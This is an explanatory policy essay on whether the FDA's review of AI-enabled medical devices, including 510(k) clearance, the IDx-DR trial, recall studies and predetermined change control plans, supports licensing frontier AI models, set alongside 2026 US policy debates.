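# FDA Review of AI Medical Devices as a Precedent for Licensing AI

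## The claim that FDA device review shows AI can be licensed

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Some of those devices now rely on artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that flags a suspected bleed on a brain scan or looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. An AI-enabled device is a product that legally counts as a medical device and uses AI for at least one function. The FDA has authorized well over a thousand AI-enabled devices. Companies need that authorization before they can sell these devices, except for some low-risk products that the law exempts.

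Under AI licensing, nobody may release an AI model, or in some proposals train one, without a regulator's permission. Some supporters of licensing argue that medical AI already needs the FDA's permission, and companies keep building it. They conclude that a government can license AI elsewhere too, including frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

The argument rests on four claims that need separate evidence. The first and most modest is that review of AI before sale is lawful and workable, meaning that an agency can hold the power to refuse a product and can process applications at a pace companies tolerate. The second is that review makes products safer. The third is that review can cope with updates, since software changes after sale. The fourth is that a method developed for single-purpose medical tools also works for general-purpose models, which people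 can use for many tasks and on which other companies build products, because licensing proposals mostly concern those models.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. An agency might handle every application on time and still authorize products that do nothing for patients. The number of authorizations is evidence mainly of whether review is workable. The precedent is narrow even on lawfulness, because the FDA's power over AI comes from medical device statutes, which give no agency power over AI sold for other purposes.

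### What the FDA reviews

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, an instrument, machine or similar article is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, and if it does not work mainly through chemical action or metabolism, as a drug does. Software can meet that definition as part of a device, like the code inside an infusion pump, or as a device by itself, like code that analyzes scans on an ordinary hospital computer. Regulators call the second kind software as a medical device (SaMD). In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of health software from the definition, including billing systems, general wellness apps and some tools that advise a doctor who can check the basis of the advice.

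Whether the FDA regulates a program, and what the maker has to show, therefore depend largely on intended use, the purpose the maker claims for the product. An image classifier sold for sorting holiday photographs is outside the FDA's authority, but the same code advertised as a melanoma detector is a device. The company then has to show that the program detects melanoma, but not that it does anything else well.

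Devices fall into three classes by risk, and the class largely decides the route to market.

| Class | Example | Usual route | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Elastic bandage | Most need no submission | Compliance with general rules on registration, labeling and the like |
| II (moderate risk) | Infusion pump | 510(k) clearance, or De Novo classification if nothing comparable exists | For 510(k), substantial equivalence to a device already legally on the market; for De Novo, that general rules and any special ones give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
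| III (high risk) | Implanted pacemaker | Premarket approval (PMA) | Direct evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials |

Most AI-enabled devices reach the market by 510(k) clearance. The maker picks a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and argues that the new product has the same intended use. The technology may differ if the differences raise no new kind of safety question and the data show that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate. A product with no predicate can take the De Novo route if its risk is low or moderate, and the product can then serve as a predicate for later ones.

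The FDA authorizes each product for a stated use, whichever review route it takes, and does not license the company or the model inside the product. A firm with a cleared stroke detector needs separate authorization to sell a lung nodule detector, even if both run on the same model. In 2017 the agency began a pilot, called Pre-Cert, to test a scheme that would vet software companies and give those with good records lighter review of each product. It concluded in 2022 that such a scheme would need new legislation. Under proposals to license frontier AI, a regulator would license the model itself, whatever its later uses, which the FDA does not do.

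### Drug approval is a different procedure

The phrase "FDA approval" tends to bring to mind the agency's approval of drugs, which is better known than its review of devices. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report proposing that the government approve frontier models before release, opens with the history of drug approval. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 with the Act that still governs the field, which required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. After the thalidomide disaster, amendments passed in 1962 also required them to prove effectiveness through clinical trials.

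Today a drug company first studies dosing and toxicity, then runs several phases of trials that may involve thousands of patients, and then submits all its results to a review team that has 6 to 10 months to decide. Congress introduced general premarket review of devices later, in 1976, and designed it for a market already full of products, so showing equivalence to an existing device became an ordinary route to market.

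In a footnote, *Certified Safe* describes the procedure for devices and software as a "slightly modified" version of the one for drugs. That description is defensible for PMA, but it considerably understates how much 510(k) clearance differs from drug approval. To get 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer has to show that its device resembles an older one, and often does so without a new clinical trial. Resemblance to an older compound would not get a new drug approved, because the maker has to show that the drug works.

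The licensing argument draws on both device review and drug review. Many AI products have gone through the FDA as devices, mostly by the 510(k) route. The agency's reputation for demanding proof comes from drug review, where it approves far fewer products and each costs much more to test. Someone who wants AI models to face the drug standard cannot use the device numbers to show that it is practical for AI.

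### Who has compared AI review to the FDA, and what they meant

Most people who have made the comparison and specified a type of FDA review had drugs in mind. The lawyer Andrew Tutt named the idea in a 2017 Administrative Law Review article, *An FDA for Algorithms*. Tutt proposed a new agency that could sort algorithms by risk, keep dangerous ones off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective, and impose disclosure rules and limits on use. Although the sorting resembles device law, the trials are the standard for drugs. Two years later, Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell published a Wired article titled "AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials."

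In May 2023 a Senate subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry. Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's before wide deployment, but did not specify which of the agency's procedures he meant. Altman asked for an agency that would license the most capable models. *Certified Safe* quotes written answers in which Altman described licensing as "common in safety-critical and other high-risk contexts," a description that covers aircraft and nuclear plants as well as medicine.

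*Certified Safe* cites the FDA's AI devices, which then numbered "over 800," in a footnote to a passage about regulating only the applications that companies build on AI models and not the models themselves. The report calls that approach "a mistake," so it cites the devices as an example of regulation it considers inadequate, not as evidence that licensing is feasible. It argues that a thief could steal a newly trained model before anyone had built an application on it, and that a company could use a dangerous model internally, where regulators of applications would not see it. It adds that those regulators lack the access to the underlying model that they would need to judge its safety.

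The scheme in *Certified Safe* is modeled on a different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each new type of aircraft. A company planning to train a model above a large threshold of computing power would first need a Training Authorization. During training, the company and the regulator would draw up a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. After training, the company would run the experiments, the regulator would verify them, and a model that passed would receive a document setting out the conditions of its use. The scheme takes some principles from the FDA's drug trials but nothing from the 510(k) route, by which most AI has passed through the FDA.

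The device argument may still be a good one, but it has less support from these earlier proposals than the slogan suggests, because they mostly drew on other regulatory models.

### The executive order of June 2026

The comparison reached the White House in the spring of 2026. In April, the AI company Anthropic had restricted its model Mythos Preview to selected partners because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. On May 6 (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026), Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order for models that might create such vulnerabilities. Companies would release these models once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*).

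Hassett, too, was talking about drugs, and the administration had far fewer staff than such a system would need. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body for frontier models, had completed 40 evaluations under voluntary agreements with companies. It had about 30 employees and had received $30 million since 2024, according to a think-tank brief cited by Federal News Network. The FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 people, according to *Certified Safe*. Any evidence the FDA's record provides about whether licensing is workable comes from an agency with an established corps of reviewers.

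President Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but called off the event. PBS reported that he disliked parts of the text and did not want to do anything that would "get in the way" of the American lead. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release. The version he signed on June 2 cut this to 30 days, according to *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, an NPR story carried by Michigan Public.

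The signed text, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process quite unlike drug approval or device clearance. Officials are to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners," whom the government helps to select. (Some news reports, including NPR's, described the 30 days as running up to public release.) The framework gives no official the power to refuse a release, and the tests cover only cyber capabilities.

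Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This withholds a power from the agencies that carry out the order but leaves Congress free to create a licensing regime by statute, so the clause is a little weaker than some descriptions of it. David Sacks, an adviser to the president and formerly the White House "AI czar," responded to worries that the order could become an "FDA for AI" by saying that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* likewise described the clause as ruling out the idea.

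### The case against, and the answer to it

Opponents of licensing accept that the FDA reviews AI but object to the burdens of such review. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer made the general argument in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023) that requiring permission slows innovation and favors the large companies that can afford to comply. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, in *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026), was relieved that the June order had avoided a "heavy-handed" process like the FDA's for new drugs. Here too, the comparison is with drug review rather than device review.

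Sacks put the objection in terms of time. In remarks on June 8 that Fox Business reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he put the American lead over China at six to nine months and warned that an FDA for AI could lose it. He had earlier called the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). If his estimate of the lead is right, a 90-day wait would use up between a third and a half of it. That calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a company can keep developing its next model while the government examines the last one, so the wait delays customers more than research.

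*Certified Safe* proposes licensing but acknowledges this objection, calling delay a "deep challenge." It offers some reasons for hope: only a few companies can afford to train models above the threshold, and regulators get faster with practice. Its evidence for the second is the fall in the FDA's median review time for new drugs, from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But 11 months is still longer than the entire lead that Sacks described. The number of applicants may also grow. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that the cost of training a model with the capabilities found at the threshold would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. The regulator would then have to let capable models escape review or take on many more applicants.

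The report's better answer is that a regulator changes a company's incentives. The regulator sets a higher bar for release than the company would set for itself, so the company does more testing, and the regulator sees the results. Voluntary review gives a much weaker incentive. Advocates of binding rules made a similar point in a letter to the Senate on September 16, 2026, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and co-signed by groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. They wrote that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as companies allow, and they asked for mandatory government standards and compulsory independent audits. The letter does not mention the FDA or ask for licenses, which shows that one can argue for binding AI rules without relying on the medical precedent.

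### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a licensing bill, the MONITOR Act, on December 3, 2026 (press release, reposted by Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a "full-on licensing regime" in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. The paper adds that the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, though the text of the June order doesn't require such approval. As of December 4, the bill had no Republican sponsor and was not law.

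Two other proposals would also create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organizations for testing. The FDA differs from all of these because device makers produce the evidence and agency staff judge it.

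A more important difference for the precedent is that a device maker says what its product is for, so an FDA reviewer looking at a melanoma detector knows what to ask. A regulator under the MONITOR Act would be reviewing a model that can write software, give medical advice and plan a chemistry experiment, with no single claimed purpose to test it against. *Certified Safe* has the same problem in specifying its list of requirements for release. It recommends that policymakers start drafting the list early, and doubts that regulators can draw up an effective plan for certifying a model without significant advances in testing methods.

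## How AI devices are cleared, and how they have performed since

### IDx-DR from application to market

Unlike a frontier model, IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, has a single claimed purpose, which is to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. When the FDA authorized it in April 2018, it became the first AI device in any field of medicine that could give a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image.

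Retinopathy treatment works best when doctors find the disease early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). IDx, an Iowa company, therefore designed its device for primary care offices. A staff member photographs each retina twice and sends the pictures to a server, where one algorithm checks that they are good enough to use. Other algorithms detect particular kinds of damage, such as small hemorrhages, and a final one combines their output to recommend either referring the patient to an eye specialist or testing again in 12 months.

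The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the device to one camera model and to adults diagnosed with diabetes but not previously with retinopathy. Clinicians are warned not to rely on it for diseases other than diabetic retinopathy, such as glaucoma.

To test the device, IDx enrolled 900 people at 10 primary care sites. The staff who operated it had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. The software was frozen beforehand so that IDx could not tune it to the results. At the same visit, a professional photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan showing the thickness of the retina. Three experienced graders at a reading center in Wisconsin, who did not know the device's output, scored the pictures on an established scale of severity.

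The device and the graders both gave a result for 819 people. The graders found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them, and the device caught 173, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly gave the all-clear to 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. IDx had deliberately recruited extra people with poorly controlled blood sugar, and correcting for that gives 87.2% and 90.7%. The goals, which the company had discussed with the FDA, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The margin on sensitivity was thin, with a 95% confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%. If the device had been wrong about all 40 people who lacked a completed grade from the reading center, sensitivity would have been 80.7%. An employee or affiliate of IDx co-wrote the trial paper, as is common in device trials.

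This test was possible because the question was narrow and experts could establish the right answer without the device. A yes-or-no question has two error rates, and a company and a regulator can agree in advance how low each must be. The intended use also determined whom to enroll, which camera to use and which mistakes to count. The device did not flag 6 of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. These cases were not counted as errors because IDx had never claimed that the device detects glaucoma.

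Doctors already had good evidence that early detection of retinopathy saves sight, so accuracy was a reasonable stand-in for benefit to patients. The trial did not follow participants to see whether they kept more of their vision.

IDx submitted its application on January 12, 2018, and the FDA granted it 89 days later. Those 89 days don't include the trial or the discussions about its goals, which came earlier. According to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, the FDA had also designated the device a "breakthrough," a status that brings priority review. Because nothing comparable was on the market, IDx took the De Novo route, and the FDA created a new category for retinal diagnostic software with its own rules, including a requirement that any later product in the category have clinical performance data.

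### The usual route and chains of predicates

Few makers of AI devices have to do as much as IDx did. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 510(k) route does not require prospective testing on people. A company with software that flags suspected brain bleeds can collect old scans, have radiologists label them, and test the software on them. Stored data is cheap and quick to use, and it lets a company gather enough cases of a rare condition. But testing on stored data misses much of what can go wrong in a clinic, such as a new operator taking a blurred picture.

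An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a stored laboratory dataset, about ten points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the trial's less experienced photographers and partly to its stricter reference standard, so not all of it reflects worse performance.

Weak evidence can also pass from one product to the next. Suppose a company gets product A cleared on thin evidence. A second company shows that its product B performs about as well as A, and a third shows that C performs about as well as B. Each comparison may be sound, but nobody has checked whether A helps patients, so the case for C is no stronger than the case for A. Small losses could also add up. If reviewers let each product be two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, the sixth in the chain could be ten points less sensitive than the first.

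Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that evidence gaps spread through chains of predicates in this way. But they counted clinical trials and did not trace the chains, so their study cannot show how often this happens.

A chain of clearances can also start from good evidence. IDx's successor company obtained clearance for one revision of IDx-DR with no new clinical data, by referring to the 2018 trial, according to a summary on Innolitics. For version 2.3, cleared in 2022, it replaced the algorithm that checks picture quality and reran the device on stored data from 850 participants in the same trial. Sensitivity was 87.7%, against 87.4% for the older version (Innolitics, *IDx-DR v2.3*). A rival, Aeye Health, also used the 510(k) route in 2022, but it ran its own trial on 531 people and reported a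 sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91% (Innolitics, *AEYE-DS*). The 510(k) route permits weak evidence, but the FDA can require more for a particular type of device when it writes the rules for that type.

### How many devices the FDA has authorized

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after an update on September 4, 2026, a date also given in the FDA's *CDRH New* log. Radiology accounted for 76% of the entries, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The yearly figures in The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* add up to 1,616 devices, with 1,230 in radiology and 154, or about 10%, in cardiology. Lee and colleagues note that nearly all AI-enabled devices reached the market by 510(k) clearance, and very few by De Novo classification or PMA. Much of the growth is recent.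 MedTech Dive reported 331 authorizations in 2025, the most in any year.

The FDA warns that its list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, is "not a comprehensive resource." Staff find devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of authorizations, so they can miss a product whose maker described it in other words. The list can also make the market look larger than it is, because each entry is a submission, and a new version of an old product may be listed separately.

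According to the page, the public summaries leave out most of the information in an application. Research on these devices relies heavily on those summaries, so when researchers write that a device had no clinical validation, they generally mean that they found no public evidence of it.

### What recalls show about the evidence

Lee and colleagues matched 950 devices on the FDA's list to the agency's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error, which accounted for 109 events. After adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, they found that devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

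The association was larger for devices made by publicly traded companies, which had 5.9 times the odds of being recalled. These companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push them to launch early. Another possibility is that large companies have more staff to handle recalls and sell to more hospitals, which gives users more chances to find faults.

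The study also found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Part of that difference is probably due to the age of the AI devices. The number cleared each year has grown quickly, and any recall of a device cleared in 2024 was an early one, because the device had been on sale for less than a year by November 2024.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accounted for time on the market by modeling how long each device lasted before a recall. They studied the 903 devices authorized up to August 2024, of which 43 (4.8%) had a recall. In a simple comparison of recall rates, devices without clinical studies look much worse than those with them.

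| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Most of that gap disappeared once the model included other device features. Devices with missing study information then had an estimated 39% higher hazard of recall (the rate at which recalls occur over time), but the 95% credible interval for the hazard ratio, 0.84 to 3.52, includes 1, the value for no effect. The paper still describes the hazard as higher because its threshold for sufficient evidence was an 80% probability of increased risk. Hardware was a much stronger predictor. Products that combined software with a physical device had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. For a typical combined product with no earlier safety reports, the estimated chance of a recall within a year is 4.9% without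 a clinical study and 3.7% with one.

Both studies link missing evidence to recalls, but the link looks much weaker in the second. Neither shows that running a clinical study prevents recalls, because a company that pays for one may also be more careful in other ways.

Many AI devices seem to fail much as other medical software does. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 recalls among 878 AI-enabled devices cleared between 1997 and March 2024. Software design was the recorded cause of 42% of the recalls, compared with 32% for software-related devices and 7% for all 510(k) devices. These causes come mainly from the manufacturers' own investigations, which were still under way in 23% of the AI cases. The paper's figures work out to about 18 recalls per 100 AI devices and 26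 per 100 other 510(k) devices, though the AI devices have had less time to fail.

Recalls are a poor measure of whether a device works, partly because a recall doesn't always take the product off the market. Federal rules define a recall as a company's "removal or correction" of a product that breaks the law. For software, the remedy is usually a correction, such as a patch or a letter to customers, and the product stays on sale. Even the most serious class of recall can be a correction. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported, for example, that Baxter corrected a breathing device in April 2026 because users had not received an addendum to the instructions about a risk of lung injury. Ren and colleagues describe the recalled devices in their cohort as "formally withdrawn from the market," which overstates what a recall usually involves.

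A more serious problem is that a device is recalled only if somebody notices a failure. A nurse can see that an infusion pump has stopped, but if software misses a small tumor, the scan looks normal, and the patient may learn of the cancer a year later without anyone connecting it to the software. A device that few hospitals use will also have few recalls, however bad it is. A recall rate of 5 or 6% therefore cannot show that the other devices are accurate, and a company with many recalls may just be better at finding its mistakes.

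### Whether patients do better

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for direct evidence of benefit from the 1,357 AI-enabled devices authorized up to December 5, 2025. They searched the FDA's summaries for links to registered clinical trials and the medical literature for published results. They could link only 34 devices, or 2.5%, to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results, and three had been tested in a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three linked trials.

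The claim of "3 actually tested" in the paper's title is stronger than this method can support. The search could miss trials that companies never registered or kept private, and some of the FDA's summaries were not available in full. The study also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the shortage of outcome trials may be a feature of device regulation generally. A study of stored scans can count as a clinical performance study without being a registered trial, so the 2.5% figure does not contradict Ren and colleagues, who found a clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices.

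Abulibdeh and colleagues also used a strict standard. They did not count accuracy or other indirect endpoints, which were what 28 of the 34 trials measured. The IDx-DR trial also measured accuracy, so it would not meet their standard, even though IDx-DR is one of the most carefully tested AI devices. This matters less for retinopathy, because doctors know how to act on a correct result and that doing so helps. Accuracy is weaker evidence of benefit for a tool that reorders a radiologist's queue of scans, and for most devices on the list nobody has publicly tested whether accuracy leads to benefit.

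### The complaint that review is too slow

Harrison.ai, an Australian company, makes software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings at once. In the United States, the company has nine clearances, covering 13 uses on chest X-rays and brain scans. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company says this difference harms American patients, especially in rural areas where a radiologist may not read an X-ray until much later. The post gives the number of countries and hospitals that use the company's products but no accuracy figures.

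In October 2025 the company petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review. Under the proposal, described in the FDA's Federal Register notice (2025), a maker with one clearance for the same or a closely related type of device could sell new ones without another submission if it monitored them after sale, trained users and disclosed certain information. As in the Pre-Cert pilot, a company's record would earn it lighter review. By statute, the petition would count as granted if the FDA did not answer within 180 days.

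The FDA refused the exemption on April 1, 2026, in a letter that Carey quotes at length in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Its main reason was that one clearance is weak evidence about a company's next product. Software that finds a suspicious spot needs different tests from software that scores how likely a spot is to be cancer, and a maker that is good at one may have no experience with the other. The agency supported this with its own files on one type of detection software. Over several years, it had put every 510(k) submission for that software on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results. Many of those makers already had a clearance for similar software.

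The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. This difficulty also makes recalls a weak safeguard, and it is a reason not to rely on monitoring after sale in place of review. The petition also included no way for the FDA to assess each company's monitoring plan. The agency suggested that makers could get part of what the company wanted by using predetermined change control plans, which authorize some future changes in advance.

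Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the exemption. RSNA, a large society of radiologists, objected that it would cover new products, including some built on new technical approaches, as well as small changes to old ones.

Harrison.ai cites the same record of holds to support its own position, arguing that if every applicant fails at first, even experienced ones, the requirements themselves should be reconsidered. It wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone in place of expensive studies in which several radiologists read the same set of cases. It also says that makers quietly drop findings from their products to get them through review, and that the FDA does not track this.

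Whether the holds support the FDA or Harrison.ai depends on what happened afterward. They would support the FDA if the extra testing led companies to fix or abandon inaccurate software, and Harrison.ai if the same software was eventually cleared unchanged after months of delay. A count of what happened to each submission after its hold, including the findings its maker removed, would help show how often each occurred.

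## Approving software updates before they are made

The FDA suggested a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to Harrison.ai as an alternative. In a PCCP, a company lists the changes it expects to make to a device and explains how it will test each one. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes later without another submission.

Without a plan, a change to a device with 510(k) clearance normally needs a new review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. The threshold is lower for a device with PMA, where most changes that affect safety or effectiveness at all require a supplement to the original application. The company decides for itself whether a change needs review, and keeps a record of those that don't.

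The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes this as a system for evaluating a device at one point in time, on the expectation that the device will stay much the same. That system suits AI software poorly because companies improve the software by adding new images to the training data and retraining the model. The new version may read some of the old images differently. A model that is left alone can also slowly become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing medical AI that changes, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events misses this decline because no one has to report it.

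### Locked and adaptive algorithms

A locked algorithm always gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version. An adaptive algorithm, also called a continually learning one, changes while it is in use. A hospital could run the same scan through it in March and in June and get two different results, even if the maker released no new version in between.

The FDA has said it will consider plans for automatic updates, and suggests that makers limit how far the software may change itself. But an agency official said the FDA had not yet authorized any adaptive AI device, MedTech Dive reported in late 2024, and *AEGIS* still describes marketed devices as generally locked. So most, and perhaps all, of the plans in force cover updates that people test before release.

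### From a proposal to a statute

The FDA proposed this approach for AI software in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. It had already tried something similar with a few genetic sequencing tests. Under the proposal, a company would describe how its algorithm might change and how it would keep the device safe through those changes. The agency described the first part as drawing a "region of potential changes" around the original device. The paper illustrated the approach with three hypothetical products.

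| Device | Change | Outcome under the 2019 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alarm | Fewer false alarms, same sensitivity | No further review |
| Intensive care alarm | Warns 15 minutes before a patient becomes unstable | FDA may require review |
| Skin lesion app for dermatologists | Works on two more phones that meet the plan's camera criteria | No further review |
| Skin lesion app for dermatologists | New version for patients to use themselves | FDA may require review |
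| Software that spots misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Alerts nurses as well as radiologists when confidence is high | No further review |
| Software that spots misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Also looks for pneumonia | FDA may require review |

In February 2020, the FDA authorized Caption Guidance, software that coaches a user through an ultrasound scan of the heart, with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), well before any statute covered such plans. In its January 2021 Action Plan, the agency promised five things. *FDA Releases AI ML Action Plan*, a summary from the American College of Radiology, lists draft guidance on PCCPs, work on good machine learning practice, more transparency for users, and methods for reducing bias and making algorithms more robust. The fifth was a pilot of real-world performance monitoring, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Releases Action Plan for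 Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Enabled Software* (2021). The law firm also reported that the FDA would publish the draft guidance in 2021, but it did not appear until April 2023.

Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4), enacted on December 29, 2022, allows the FDA to approve or clear a plan for future changes to a device. The company can then make changes consistent with the plan without further submissions. The device has to be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company cannot get a poor product authorized by promising to fix it. For a 510(k) device, the changed version must also remain substantially equivalent to the predicate.

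Section 515C also limits the chains of predicates through which weak evidence can spread. A competitor may compare its product only with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one the maker later changed under its plan. The changed version can become a predicate after its own 510(k) review.

The final guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), came out on December 4, 2024. It is stricter than the 2019 proposal about changes to a device's intended use. In 2019 the FDA was willing to consider some planned changes of this kind, such as a move from flagging early signs of a disease to helping diagnose it. Now a planned change has to stay within the intended use. Even changes to the indications for use (the condition and patients the device is for) are mostly excluded, because the agency thinks it would struggle to judge their safety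 in advance.

The April 2023 draft covered only machine learning, but the final text, issued in December, covered all AI-enabled devices. It also allowed limited changes to a device's indications, such as specifying that the software works with an additional device. The FDA reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025. The 2025 version keeps the same three-part plan, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a decision flowchart and example scenarios like those in the December text. The changes that mattered to companies seem to have been made between the draft and the December text.

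### What goes into a plan

A plan opens with a description of the planned modifications, which the FDA wants to be limited in number and specific enough to test. Suitable modifications include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from more makes of scanner, and improving performance for a particular group within the population the device already serves. The company also states how often it expects to update the device and whether every hospital will get the same version.

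The next part is the modification protocol, which covers how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The company has to set its acceptance criteria in advance. Its test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites, since a model can do well on scans from a hospital it has learned from and badly on scans from elsewhere.

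If a change fails its test and the company cannot resolve the failure, it must record the result and leave the change out. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the final guidance softened this rule. A company may test again if it resolves the problem, or if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

The third part is an impact assessment, in which the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some groups of patients. The company has to consider the changes both individually and together, because two updates that are harmless alone might interact.

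Fibresolve is software for diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its maker retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorized with the original device, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the old one. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets, and the company had to check that the update was not materially worse for subgroups of patients.

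The maker carries out these checks itself. In 2019 the FDA expected periodic reports on updates and performance. But under the 2024 guidance, a company records each change in its own quality system (the procedures and files every device maker must keep) and summarizes past changes the next time it submits the device for review. Agency staff may therefore not see the test results for a 510(k) device when an update goes out, although they can inspect the records. A company that departs from its plan risks having the product treated as "adulterated and misbranded," which can lead to seizure or an injunction.

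### An invented example

Suppose a company sells software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan allows it to retrain the model for new scanners if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity stays above 0.90. The test set for each new scanner contains 300 X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung.

The retrained model finds 282 of the 300, or 94%. The lower bound of the Wilson interval, a standard method, is about 91%, so the company can release the update. If the model had found 276, or 92%, the lower bound would have been about 88% and the update would have failed, even though 92% is above 90%. The interval allows for luck in the choice of cases, so the model has to find at least 281 of the 300 to pass.

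The size of the test set matters as much as the pass mark. A model that found 2,760 of 3,000 cases would also have a sensitivity of 92%, but the lower bound of its confidence interval would be about 91%, so it would pass. A plan that gave the threshold without the number of cases would let the company choose how hard the test was. The plan would also need to set a minimum specificity, since software that flagged every X-ray would have perfect sensitivity.

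Repeated testing can also weaken the standard. A model whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% has about a 1.7% chance of passing on 300 cases. If the company made 20 such models and tested each on a fresh set, the chance that at least one would pass is about 29%. The rule on failed tests therefore matters, and a reviewer would want to know how many attempts the plan allows.

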